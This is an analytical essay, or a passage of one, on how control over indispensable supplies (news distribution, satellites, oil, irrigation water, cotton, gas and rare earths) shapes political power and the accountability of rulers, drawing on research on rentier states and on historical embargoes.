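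Within a week the government had offered amendments and Facebook had agreed to restore the news. The amendments required the treasurer to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers, and to give the platform a month's notice, before applying the law to it. Facebook signed deals, and the treasurer did not bring it under the arbitration rules. But in 2024 Meta announced that it would not renew the deals, and the government responded with a plan to charge platforms that refuse to make such deals.

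Canada passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta began blocking news there in August. It kept the block while wildfires drove tens of thousands of Canadians from their homes, despite the prime minister's protests. The government did not give Meta the exemption it wanted, and Meta did not pay. Google had also threatened to remove news, but agreed to pay C$100 million a year.

Australia's bill was still before parliament when Facebook blocked news, so ministers could change it without repealing anything, and the treasurer's discretion gave them an easy way to exempt Facebook. Canada's law had already passed and covered any platform that met its criteria. Meta had also become less interested in news by 2023, and early tracking data showed Canadians using Facebook about as much as before the block.

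Meta also had to consider other countries. Suppose a price cap would cost the well's owner 20 a month, and locking the well would cost him 50 in lost sales. If he owns only that well, he would do better to accept the cap, so a council that knows his accounts can ignore his threat. But if he owns wells in five such towns, and the other four would copy the cap, accepting it would cost him 100 a month. If locking one well deters the other towns, he loses only 50 and is 50 a month better off. A global supplier can therefore accept a loss in one country that a local supplier could not, and Meta lost very little by fighting.

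News on a social network is far from indispensable, since anyone can go straight to a newspaper's website. The publishers lost readers, but the public could manage, so Canada's government could wait. Removing news also complied with the law, which charged platforms for carrying it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a company withdrew something that people could not replace.

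### When withholding backfires

A threat to stop supply protects a supplier best while officials are still deciding what to do and the public has not noticed. The supplier must be able to bear the stoppage longer than its users can and have enough business elsewhere to survive retaliation, as HSBC did. It also helps if officials can back down quietly, as Australia's treasurer could. SpaceX meets only some of these conditions. Its Starlink service has 12 million customers in more than 160 countries, but SpaceX launches most of its rockets from American soil with American licences, so it could not easily move its business elsewhere.

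An actual stoppage changes the politics because it harms identifiable people on a known date. On October 15, 2026, two days after the restrictions on Ukraine began, nine senators, four of them Republicans, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. House members wrote in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) that Congress should think carefully before giving SpaceX more than $700 million to provide rural broadband. Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee in January, told Musk that the affair called into question every contract the government has with the company. Officials who had relied on SpaceX for years without asking who could cut off its service were now asking publicly, and they were asking the same question about AI after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

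Cutting those contracts would be hard for the same reason the administration kept them in 2025. A government that depends on a supplier can investigate it at once, but can't punish it severely until it has a replacement, unless it is prepared to use emergency powers or seize the supplier's assets. This protects the supplier for some years, even after a stoppage has turned people against it, and gives officials a strong reason to build an alternative in that time.

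Mike Turner, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said on December 6 that the next Congress would debate whether the Pentagon should own its satellite system, but he proposed no bill and gave no date. *Elon Musk’s influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he objects to anyone but the president having "a switch" at home.

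## Do rulers who live on resource revenue become less accountable?

Public ownership is an obvious remedy when a private supplier has too much power. If the Pentagon owned the satellites it relies on, for example, no company could switch them off. But a government that takes over the supply of a resource may also earn money from it, and a government with its own income depends less on its citizens.

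Suppose the mayor of the town with one well owns the well and sells water to passing caravans. In Richard Emerson's terms, the caravan money gives the town less power over the mayor, because he depends less on the town. That would be true even if every household had enough stored water and never bought any from him.

### A ruler who doesn't need taxes

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Michael Ross (2001) traces the modern idea of the rentier state to two writers on the Middle East. In 1970 Hussein Mahdavy used the term for a state that receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments". Hazem Beblawi later added that the rents must go directly to the state, and that only a few people produce them while everyone else helps to distribute or spend them. Oil revenue and Egypt's Suez Canal fees fit this definition. Farm exports don't, because they employ many people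 and the money goes mostly to private growers. Some writers on AI borrow the condition that few people produce the revenue when they warn of an "intelligence curse".

The argument is that rulers share power when they need taxes that people can avoid paying. Suppose the mayor has no caravan money. He can collect only 60 from the households by force, because they hide grain from his men. If he lets an elected council approve the taxes, the households will pay 90. The council will block some of his plans, which he counts as a loss of 20. That leaves him with 70, which is more than he can take by force, so he agrees to the council.

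If the ruler also receives 200 a year from the caravans, a council would still bring in an extra 30, but that 30 is less useful to him when he already has 260 than when he has 60. If he values it at only 10, he will keep making decisions alone. He may also stop taxing the households altogether, and then they have less reason to ask what he does with the money.

Historians of early modern England and France have described bargains in which kings who wanted taxes had to concede representation. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that taxation had the same effect in the Middle East. He thought heavy taxes there had produced revolts, especially in the countryside, but little pressure for democracy.

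Low taxes are only part of what Ross called the rentier effect. A ruler with oil money can also hand out jobs and subsidies, and can keep merchants, unions and associations too dependent on the state to organise against it. Ross also described a repression effect, in which the ruler spends the money on soldiers and police, and a modernisation effect, which requires no action by the ruler. Economic growth usually moves people into factories and offices, where they gain skills and bargaining power, but a country can get rich from oil while most of its people work in neither.

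Iran shows that none of this is guaranteed. Mahdavy's study was mostly about Iran, and the sociologist Theda Skocpol later observed that much of the shah's oil wealth had gone to the military. Yet a revolution overthrew him in 1979, when oil prices were high. The regime that followed also lived on oil and was not a democracy either.

### What Ross found

Ross tested the argument on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 (perfect autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) and measured how well its oil exports, as a percentage of GDP, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for income, the country's earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, membership in the OECD (a group of rich industrial countries) and the year.

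Each additional percentage point of oil exports was associated with a democracy score about 0.035 points lower. For a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait, that comes to about 1.5 points out of 10. Other minerals had a slightly larger effect. As Beblawi's definition would lead us to expect, farm exports were not associated with less democracy.

Oil also makes a country richer, and richer countries tend to be more democratic, which offsets part of the harm. Suppose a country of 20 million people with an income of $1,720 a head, the average in Ross's data, starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year. Oil would then make up 22.5 percent of its larger economy, lowering its democracy score by 0.78 points. The higher income would raise the score by about 0.24, for a net loss of 0.54. Ross put the net loss at 0.93 for a country starting at $800 a head and 0.16 for one starting at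 $8,000.

The Arabian Peninsula accounts for much of the result. When Ross controlled for whatever else might set its seven states apart, the effect of oil fell by about 60 percent but remained statistically significant.

His evidence on the three channels is weaker. If oil protects autocrats by keeping taxes low, the estimated effect of oil should shrink once taxation is included in the calculation.

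| What Ross added to the calculation | Change in oil's estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Share of government revenue from personal, corporate and sales taxes | 17% smaller |
| Government spending on goods, services and wages | 7% smaller |
| Size of government relative to the economy | none |
| Military spending | 6% smaller |
| Soldiers as a share of the labour force | 7% larger |

Of the explanations Ross tested, taxation has the most support, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained. It mattered only when he measured it a year before the political score, and the link faded with a gap of two or three years, which is odd if taxes work by slowly building institutions. Higher military spending was only weakly associated with less democracy. Among the measures of modernisation, countries with more people in industrial jobs were more democratic, but Ross found little sign that oil kept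 people out of those jobs. Schooling, life expectancy and city living made no detectable difference. He called these tests suggestive, not conclusive.

### Two centuries of data

Ross compared countries with each other as well as over time, but oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Bad government can also make a country look more reliant on oil by leaving it with little else to export. A common remedy, called fixed effects, is to compare each country only with its own baseline. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

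In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts, using data going back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, they found only eight where democracy tended to fall as resource income rose. In 19 it tended to rise, and in the other 26 there was no clear pattern. Their main calculation, covering 163 countries, linked more oil income to slightly more democracy.

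Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and raised two objections. One was that Haber and Menaldo had compared the 53 oil states with their own past. Most of those states did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but they fell behind countries without oil, which moved further and faster toward democracy.

The other objection was that countries produced very little oil for most of the two centuries. No country produced any before 1860, and in 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced new contracts on them. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. Before the 1970s, then, many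 rulers of oil countries were not yet living on oil in the sense Mahdavy and Beblawi meant.

They therefore split the record at 1980. The table gives the chance that a country would become a democracy in any one year.

| Period | Oil worth less than $100 a head | More than $100 a head | More than $500 a head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

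At the rates in the bottom row, a country without much oil would have about a 53 percent chance of becoming a democracy over twenty years. The chance would be 27 percent for a country above the $100 line and 14 percent for a major producer. Between the two periods, the rate barely changed for oil producers as a group but more than doubled for other countries.

The same break appears when Andersen and Ross use Haber and Menaldo's method, which gives each country a separate baseline and adjusts for democratic change in the surrounding region. The estimated effect of oil depends on where they put the break. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person is associated with a democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, that is one point lower after five years if the break comes in 1980, and 4.7 points lower if it comes in 1984. They estimate that oil explains about 3 percent of the variation in democracy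 scores among producers after 1984, so other factors account for most of it.

Autocracies are more likely to leave gaps in their statistics, and researchers usually drop any country-year with a gap, so the samples used by both sides lean towards democracies. In 2017 the political scientist Ranjit Lall filled the gaps with statistical estimates instead. His results supported Andersen and Ross's view that oil was associated with less democracy, but only after the nationalisations.

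Haber and Menaldo's method may also often miss moderate effects. *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data* concludes that studies of countries over time can detect only very strong effects. That paper is about the effects of democracy rather than oil's effects on it, but the data are of the same kind. If such data show no modest harm from oil, that is weak evidence that there is none.

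Ahmadov's *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (2013) pooled the results of 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy. The link was too large to dismiss, but it varied a lot between regions and with countries' political and economic institutions. Oil did not seem to affect democracy by holding back incomes or urban growth. It might do so by holding back education, although Ross (2001) found no sign of that.

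Latin America is the clearest exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues that the rich in very unequal countries fear democracy because the poor majority may vote to tax them. Oil money makes those taxes less necessary, so the rich have less reason to back a dictator. The rentier argument is also based on the premise that oil replaces taxes, but it leads to the opposite conclusion.

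By 2013, in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross was making a narrower claim, that petroleum, rather than minerals in general, makes authoritarian regimes last longer. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that oil turns democracies into dictatorships. *Oil discoveries and democracy*, by Masi and Ricciuti, describes conflicting studies of countries that are already democratic. Some find that oil makes democracies more stable, and others find no such benefit.

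### Who gets the money

If the nationalisations of the 1970s explain the change, a resource's political effect depends on who collects the income from it. Suppose the town's well earns 100 a year from the caravans. If a foreign company owns it, the company might keep 90 and pay the mayor 10, so he still has to tax the households. If twenty local merchants own it, the mayor can get the money only by taxing them, and they have the means to resist him and good reason to want a council and an honest judge. The mayor gets the whole 100 without anybody's agreement only if he owns the well.

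Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal argued in a 2010 book on the former Soviet republics that oil has harmful results only where the government dominates the industry, according to Andersen and Ross's summary.

Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove nationalisation caused the break, because records of who nationalised what, and when, are not reliable enough. The timing is suggestive, since expropriations peaked between 1973 and 1976, but oil prices also jumped in 1973–74 and again in 1978–79. Higher prices alone don't fully explain the break, because the researchers measured oil by its value, and the same value per person was associated with different politics before and after it. Oil may also have always protected autocrats, with the effect becoming visible only when democracy began to spread quickly elsewhere. There were too few big producers before the 1970s to rule this out from the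 early figures.

Ownership can't be the whole story in any case, because the Norwegian state owns much of Norway's oil.

### Norway and Kuwait

Norway established its parliament in 1814, and its governments have been answerable to it since 1884. When companies found a major oilfield in Norwegian waters in 1969, the country already had a working tax system, a professional civil service, independent courts and newspapers that could embarrass a minister. Parliament decided how to license the fields, what to tax and how much of the proceeds to save. Norwegians went on paying high taxes. A prime minister who wanted to live off the oil and ignore voters would have needed the consent of the parliament they elected.

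Kuwait's ruling family once got much of its income from merchants who traded in pearls and other goods, and the merchants expected a say in return. In 1938 they forced the ruler to accept an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946. The political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for much of the time since 1963, and it has been more powerful than most in the region, but the emir has repeatedly suspended it, most recently in 2024.

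The institutions that existed before the oil explain a lot of the difference between Norway and Kuwait. Norway's institutions determined who would control the money, while Kuwait had few that could take control of it from the ruler. In *Natural Resources Curse or Blessing*, Ploeg (2011) considers a similar contrast in economic growth, asking why countries such as Norway and Botswana have done well from their resources when so many others have not.

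But the contrast between Norway and Kuwait would look much the same if oil had no political effect. Norway is still a democracy and Kuwait still has a ruling family, as was the case before oil. Kuwait's ruler got rid of the merchants' council before the country exported any oil. The two countries also differ in income, size, region and history, and in how much oil they have. In 1995 fuel exports were worth 13 percent of Norway's economy and 46 percent of Kuwait's. Comparing only two countries can't show which of these differences mattered.

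Comparing Kuwait with Jordan, a similar monarchy without oil, is an imperfect test of oil's effect because Jordan has lived partly on foreign aid, which is also a kind of rent. Comparing Jordan with itself over time is more useful. Laurie Brand found that when aid and money sent home by Jordanians abroad fell in the 1980s, pressure for political representation grew. The rentier argument predicts this, though an economic slump can make people angry with a government for simpler reasons.

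### Control of the water itself

Oil exporters sell mostly to foreigners, so the rentier argument would apply equally to a resource that the ruler's own people never use. A ruler who controls the water his subjects farm with has more direct power over them, because he can ruin any of them by cutting off their supply.

The historian Karl August Wittfogel based a theory of government on the control of water in *Oriental Despotism* (1957). He argued that large dams and canals needed thousands of workers and somebody to direct them. In his account, whoever directed the workers also controlled the water, and could take more from the farmers than any European king would have dared. His examples included ancient Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and India. Haber's *Where Does Democracy Thrive* similarly argues that whoever controls the water rights can take the farmer's entire surplus. The participation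 constraint allows this because the farmer's outside option is a field without water.

Anthropologists and historians attacked Wittfogel's theory. He had claimed that irrigation gave rise to the state, but archaeologists showed that states had existed for centuries, sometimes millennia, before large irrigation works. In Egypt, local people often ran the canals. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that farmers can build and manage irrigation themselves, and some of the Spanish systems she described had lasted for centuries.

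None of this settles whether irrigated societies were more autocratic, however they began. Bentzen, Kaarsen and Wingender (2012), in *Irrigation and Autocracy*, were the first to test that with statistics. They could not simply compare countries with more and fewer canals, because a strong ruler may build canals as well as the other way round. So they measured how much farmers would gain from irrigation, using a United Nations database that divides the world into small squares:

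1. For each square, the database uses soil, temperature and sunlight to work out whether crops could grow there at all.
2. It estimates the harvest with rain alone, and then with as much water as the crops could use.
3. The economists took each country's farmland and calculated the share where irrigation would more than double the harvest.

Egypt scores 1 on this measure and Britain scores 0. Building a dam cannot change a country's score. The economist Ola Olsson told ScienceNordic that this solves the usual problem of identifying which places depended on irrigation in the past.

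The researchers then compared the scores with how democratic 160 countries were between 1991 and 2010, on a scale from −10 to +10. Countries that scored 1 were 9.7 points less democratic than countries that scored 0. The gap fell to 5.8 points when they compared only countries on the same continent, and it was about 7 in most other versions of the analysis, including those that adjusted for oil production or income. The published version of *Irrigation and Autocracy*, from 2017, put the gap at about six points and reported a similar pattern among regions of the same country.

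Six points is a very large difference, more than a quarter of the scale, but it's hard to be sure that irrigation produced it. The irrigation score largely measures how dry a country is, and dry places differ from wet ones in other ways besides irrigation. Qatar scores the same as Egypt, although it never had anything like Egypt's waterworks. Bentzen and colleagues addressed some of this by showing that the result holds without the countries that score exactly 1, and also after accounting for rainfall and temperature. But among 312 premodern farming societies, the correlation between the score and actual irrigation was only 0.31, so the score is a rough guide to which societies depended on canals.

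A separate test on premodern societies comes closer to Wittfogel's mechanism. Societies in places where irrigation would have helped farming most were more likely to have a ruling elite whose power rested on control of natural resources. Private landowners could also gain this kind of power. In Persia in the early twentieth century, a rich family could buy desert land, pay for a water system and attract hundreds of tenants, who then had nowhere else to get water. The geographer Commadore B. Fisher wrote that such tenants were "easily reduced to virtual slavery".

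A rival explanation has more to do with taxes than with closing gates. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2013) argue in *Geography, Transparency and Institutions* that what matters is how easily a ruler can see what farmers produce. Egyptian officials could use the height of the Nile flood to estimate roughly how much grain each district would grow, so farmers could not plead a bad harvest. The mayor settled for a council because households could hide a third of what they owed. If he could have seen into every barn, he would have collected the full 90 by force and conceded nothing. On this account, the ruler of an irrigated country lives on taxes but, like an oil ruler, does not need consent.

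Evidence from Mesopotamia, one of Wittfogel's own cases, suggests that even rulers of irrigated land sometimes had to bargain. *The Origins of Political Institutions* follows 44 Mesopotamian states from 3050 to 1750 BCE and finds that elites shared more power and gave farmers stronger rights to use the land where growing conditions were harsher. It proposes that when investment yielded little, elites had to promise farmers a share of the benefits to get them to cooperate.

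Most of these countries no longer live mainly by farming, so control of canals today can't explain the gap in the modern figures. Bentzen and colleagues think that landowners and rulers who gained power through water kept that power afterwards, and were better able to resist democracy when it spread to other countries. The gap is smaller among former colonies, where European conquest disrupted the older order. If this explanation is right, political control that began with an indispensable good can last long after people stop needing that good. Bentzen and colleagues don't expect the process to be quick in either direction, and doubt that Sweden would become a dictatorship overnight if its climate became like Egypt's.

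## What have states gained by cutting off supplies?

A ruler who controls a canal can ruin a village of his own subjects, but a state that controls something foreigners need has less power over them, because it can't tax or arrest them and they can usually find another source if they have time. Governments have still tried to pressure other countries by withholding cotton, oil, gas and metals. For each attempt, we can ask how much of the supply the state controlled, what it demanded and got, how users adapted, and what the supplier lost.

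Threats to cut off supplies are probably more effective than they look from the historical record, because suppliers rarely have to carry out the most frightening ones. Actual cut-offs tend to involve targets that doubted the threat or thought they could bear the loss.

### Cotton and British recognition

In 1860 the American South grew about four-fifths of the cotton that Britain imported. Cotton was Britain's largest manufacturing industry, most of it in Lancashire in the north-west of England, and people at the time reckoned that at least a fifth of the English population lived off it. James Henry Hammond, a senator from South Carolina, had told the Senate in 1858 that cotton was king and that England would "topple headlong" if the South supplied none for three years.

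When the American Civil War began in April 1861, the Confederates wanted Britain to recognise them as an independent country and, if possible, to break the Union's naval blockade. They withheld their cotton to pressure Britain into acting. The Confederate Congress never passed an embargo law, but planters, merchants and local committees stopped most of the 1861 crop from being exported, and growers later planted less and burned some of their cotton.

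The South withheld its cotton at a bad time. The American harvests of 1859 and 1860 had been enormous, so British merchants held several months' supply of raw cotton, and their warehouses were also full of unsold cloth. Lancashire could therefore ignore the threat at first, and some mill owners even gained because their stocks rose in value. Eugene Brady argued in 1963 that this glut of cloth, rather than a lack of cotton, caused much of the early unemployment.

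The real shortage came in 1862, when Britain imported 524 million pounds of cotton, down from 1,391 million in 1860. By December nearly half a million people in the cotton districts were living on poor relief or charity. But the price had risen several times over, which brought in cotton from elsewhere. India's shipments to Britain roughly doubled in two years, and its share of British imports rose from about 15 to 75 percent. Spinners hated Indian cotton, which was dirty and had short fibres that snapped, but they adjusted their machines and used it. Egypt's crop grew about fivefold between 1860 and 1865.

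Britain never recognised the Confederacy. It declared itself neutral in May 1861, which let the Confederates borrow money and buy goods in Britain as a party to a war. That declaration was a response to the fighting and the blockade, since British mills still had plenty of cotton. Ministers came closest to intervening in the autumn of 1862, when the cotton shortage was near its worst. The foreign secretary, Earl Russell, and the chancellor, William Gladstone, wanted to propose an armistice, but most of the cabinet refused. Intervening could have meant war with the Union, which could attack Canada and British shipping. The Union had also just stopped a Confederate invasion at Antietam, and Lincoln had announced that he would free the slaves in rebel territory, so helping the South would look like helping slavery. Some historians add that Britain was buying a lot of wheat from the Northern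 states, though others doubt that this affected the decision much.

Cotton was by far the Confederacy's most valuable export, and withholding it deprived the government of money when it needed to buy weapons. The Confederate attorney general, Judah Benjamin, had proposed shipping at least 100,000 bales to England at once, to sell or borrow against. In 1861 the Union had too few ships to stop this. By the time the Confederates changed their minds, the blockade was much tighter. They exported perhaps half a million bales in the last three years of the war, compared with about 10 million in the three years before the war. The blockade caused most of that drop, but the embargo held back cotton in the year when it was easiest to export.

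### Oil in 1973–74

Arab oil producers were in a stronger position. In October 1973 they pumped about 20.8 million barrels a day, two-fifths of the 50.8 million available outside the communist countries. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on October 6 to recover land that Israel had occupied in 1967. On October 17, with the war still going on, Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production by 5 percent a month until Israel withdrew from that land and the Palestinians got their rights. A few days later, after the United States announced $2.2 billion of military aid to Israel, they also banned all oil sales to America. They extended the ban to the Netherlands, and later to Portugal, South Africa and Rhodesia.

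The production cut took oil off the world market, while the ban only restricted where the remaining oil could go. By December, Arab output was down by 5 million barrels a day, and producers elsewhere had made up only a little of it, which left the non-communist world about 9 percent short.

Oil still reached the embargoed countries because one country's oil can replace another's. Iran, a large producer, took no part in the embargo. Suppose an Arab tanker is bound for Rotterdam and an Iranian one for Genoa. If the Arab producers forbid the first delivery, the oil company can swap the two destinations, and both ports get as much as before, apart from the cost of a longer voyage. The big Western oil companies made swaps like this all winter, partly to avoid having to choose between angry governments. One later estimate for the American government put the shortfalls in the United States, Western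 Europe and Japan within a couple of percentage points of each other, although Arab ministers had classed some of those countries as enemies and others as friends. Washington's own price controls and clumsy rules for sharing out fuel caused much of the queuing at American petrol stations.

The official price of Gulf crude rose from $3.01 a barrel in early October 1973 to $11.65 in January 1974. At those prices, a producer that cut its sales from 100 barrels to 75 would take in $874 instead of $301. Saudi Arabia's oil revenue was about five times as large in 1974 as in 1973. So the cut-off paid for itself, which is very unusual. It's hard to say how much of the price rise was due to politics, because demand for oil was already outrunning supply and Iran, which had no quarrel with Israel, pushed for high prices as hard as anyone.

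The same threat had failed six years earlier because the oil market was not yet tight. Several Arab states banned oil sales to the United States, Britain and West Germany during the war of June 1967, but American companies still had spare wells, which they no longer had by 1973. They opened these wells, which they had been keeping partly shut, and the ban collapsed within three months.

The producers gained mostly public statements. On November 6, 1973, the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation and spoke of the legitimate rights of the Palestinians. Japan, which imported nearly all its oil, called for a full withdrawal on November 22 and said that it might have to reconsider its policy towards Israel. Arab ministers then spared most of the Europeans, and later Japan, from further cuts. These were real changes, and some lasted, but European governments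 gave up very little by issuing a declaration, and Wagner's argument allows for concessions of this kind.

The United States was the main target of the Arab oil embargo, but it gave the Arab ministers less than they had asked for. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, negotiated an Israeli pullback from the Suez Canal in January 1974. He had other reasons to want one, including keeping the Soviet Union out, but the embargo made it more urgent. When the producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March, Israel still held nearly all the land it had taken in 1967 and was still receiving American weapons. In a 1988 study, the political scientist Roy Licklider compared five of the target countries and concluded that the oil weapon had changed their statements far more than their actions.

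Oil users took about a decade to adapt. Importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, and its members agreed to hold emergency stocks. France built nuclear plants, and companies opened fields in Alaska and the North Sea that would have lost money at $3 a barrel. The share of world oil produced by OPEC, the exporters' organisation that included the main Arab producers, fell from about half in 1973 to less than a third in 1985. The price collapsed the next year. By then the producers had enjoyed more than ten very profitable years, so this late loss doesn't make the embargo a bad deal for them.

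### Russian gas

Gas looks like a better weapon than oil because it's harder to move, and a pipeline can't be rerouted like a tanker. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports, and almost all of the gas imported by a few members, such as Finland and Bulgaria.

Gazprom, the state-controlled company that runs Russia's pipeline exports, stopped offering extra gas for quick sale in the second half of 2021 and let its storage sites in Europe run low. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In March, President Vladimir Putin ordered "unfriendly" countries to pay for their gas through rouble accounts. Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April and Finland in May, after they refused. It then reduced the flow through Nord Stream, the main pipeline to Germany, in steps, blaming a turbine that needed repair, and stopped it at the start of September. The Kremlin's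 spokesman said Western sanctions had caused the supply problems, which would end when the sanctions were lifted. Three weeks later, explosions wrecked most of the Nord Stream pipes.

Russia got some of what it asked for. Several large buyers, including companies in Germany and Italy, opened the accounts. But European support for Ukraine grew. By the end of 2022, the European Union had adopted nine packages of sanctions against Russia, including a ban on most Russian oil, and its members were sending Ukraine heavy weapons.

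The threat to cut off gas had arguably worked better before Gazprom carried it out. In the spring of 2022, German ministers argued that stopping Russian gas at once would put hundreds of thousands of people out of work, and the European Union left pipeline gas out of its sanctions. Europeans kept paying Russia for energy through the first months of the war because they feared losing it, and Russia could no longer use that fear once Gazprom had closed the pipes.

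Europe adapted quickly, but at great expense. It bought liquefied gas that arrives by ship, much of it American, and more pipeline gas from Norway. Germany had no terminal for unloading liquefied gas when the war began, but it opened one in December 2022 after about 200 days of construction. Households and factories used less gas, and the winter was mild. Russia's share of EU gas imports fell to about 15 percent in 2023, including liquefied gas. The benchmark gas price had risen from under €20 a megawatt-hour in early 2021 to more than €300 in August 2022, and EU governments set aside more than €600 billion to shield consumers. Countries outside the dispute also bore some of the burden. Europe outbid Pakistan for shiploads of gas, and Pakistan had blackouts.

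For most of 2022 Gazprom earned more by selling less gas, as the Arab producers had with oil in 1973. But it had lost its best customers, and the fields that supplied them can't send gas to China without new pipelines. Its pipeline deliveries to the European Union fell from about 140 billion cubic metres in 2021 to about 25 billion in 2023, when it reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years. Russia could afford this because the state earned far more from oil than from gas. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* similarly argues that financial sanctions on Russia did not stop the war because Moscow could pay for it as long as someone bought its oil.

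### Rare earths, and a fishing captain

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Most are fairly common in the ground, but separating them from each other is slow and polluting. Manufacturers use small amounts of them in magnets, lasers and many other products. China mined about 97 percent of the world's supply in 2010.

In September of that year a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan detained its captain. China demanded his release. About two weeks later, traders reported that Chinese customs officers were holding back rare earths bound for Japan. Japan let the captain go on September 24.

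Japan released a detained Chinese fishing captain in 2010 after China reportedly stopped rare earth exports to Japan, but the connection is uncertain. China denied that there was an embargo, and the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later found no consistent drop in Japanese import records that would prove one. China had already cut its export quotas for every country that summer, so some shipments would have been late anyway. It was also putting pressure on Japan in other ways, such as detaining four Japanese employees of a construction company. Japan refused the apology and compensation that Beijing asked for next, and kept the disputed islands.

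Japan took the episode seriously, whatever had actually happened to the shipments. The government and a trading company invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian miner, and manufacturers learned to use less of the scarcest metals. Over the next decade or so, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90 percent to around 60. Japan, the United States and the European Union also won a World Trade Organization case against China's export quotas, which China dropped in 2015. Beijing got at most one prisoner released through the brief scare, and Japan spent more than ten years reducing, but not ending, its dependence on China.

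### Licences in place of an embargo

China's next attempt was much better designed. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced high tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. These included dysprosium and terbium, which keep the magnets in electric cars and missiles working when they get hot. Officials decide on each application separately, so they can delay supplies to an American arms maker while letting a German washing-machine company have what it needs, or let every buyer have just enough to get by.

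The restrictions caused shortages within weeks. China's exports of rare-earth magnets in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it had run out of parts. By then both countries had cut their highest tariffs, but Washington complained that China wasn't issuing the licences, and it restricted sales to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane. In June each government agreed to ease its restrictions in return for the other doing the same.

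In October 2025 China announced a far broader package. It added five more elements, processing equipment and some battery materials, and China also claimed control over products made abroad with its rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the United States has long used the same kind of extraterritorial rule for semiconductors. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea at the end of the month. The United States halved one of its tariffs on Chinese goods, from 20 to 10 percent, and postponed for a year a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended the October package for a year, before most of it had taken effect.

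The suspension was due to end on November 10, 2026, but the day before, Beijing extended it to January 10, 2027, while the two sides negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The suspension covers six notices, as Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) reports. Later in November, China also extended a separate pause on restrictions that apply only to minerals going to the United States, until January 27, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). Neither pause ever covered the licensing of the first seven elements, which remains in force. Beijing has therefore gained from holding back the second set of controls while continuing to use the first.

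The Council on Foreign Relations essay treats this as the most important economic development of 2025. The European Union had accepted high American tariffs without retaliating, while China got the Trump administration to roll back its tariffs and narrow some planned export restrictions. The essay credits China's success both to its restrictions on metals such as dysprosium and to its refusal to buy American farm goods such as soybeans, which hurt states whose votes Trump needed. The effects of the two can't be separated precisely, but Washington had asked for licences in the June exchange, which suggests that the metals mattered a good deal.

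The concessions also did the United States little harm. Trump disliked cutting tariffs, but most economists think that American tariffs mainly cost American buyers. And China was largely asking the United States to undo things it had only just done. In the economist Thomas Schelling's terms, that is closer to deterrence than to compellence, which means making someone act against a settled policy and is usually harder. China hasn't used rare earths to win anything as large as a change in American policy on Taiwan.

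### Weaponised interdependence

Political scientists had expected something like this, though mainly from the United States. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. For example, each bank that joins a payment network makes it more attractive to other banks. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they called the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they called the chokepoint effect. Their main example of both was SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

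Hirschman's small country was exposed because it traded mostly with one large partner. In Farrell and Newman's account, two countries that hardly trade with the United States can still be exposed to it, because their payments to each other pass through a hub that American officials can reach. To use a hub this way, a government also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders, and not every country with an important company has them.

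Rare earths fit this scheme only partly, since China's position comes from decades of cheap refining rather than from network effects. But the licensing system still lets Beijing both restrict supply and gather information about buyers. Western companies complained in 2025 that they had to give details of their products and customers when applying for licenses. Chinese officials could learn from those details who needs what and how badly, and then target later restrictions much more precisely.

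### Will the rare-earth leverage last?

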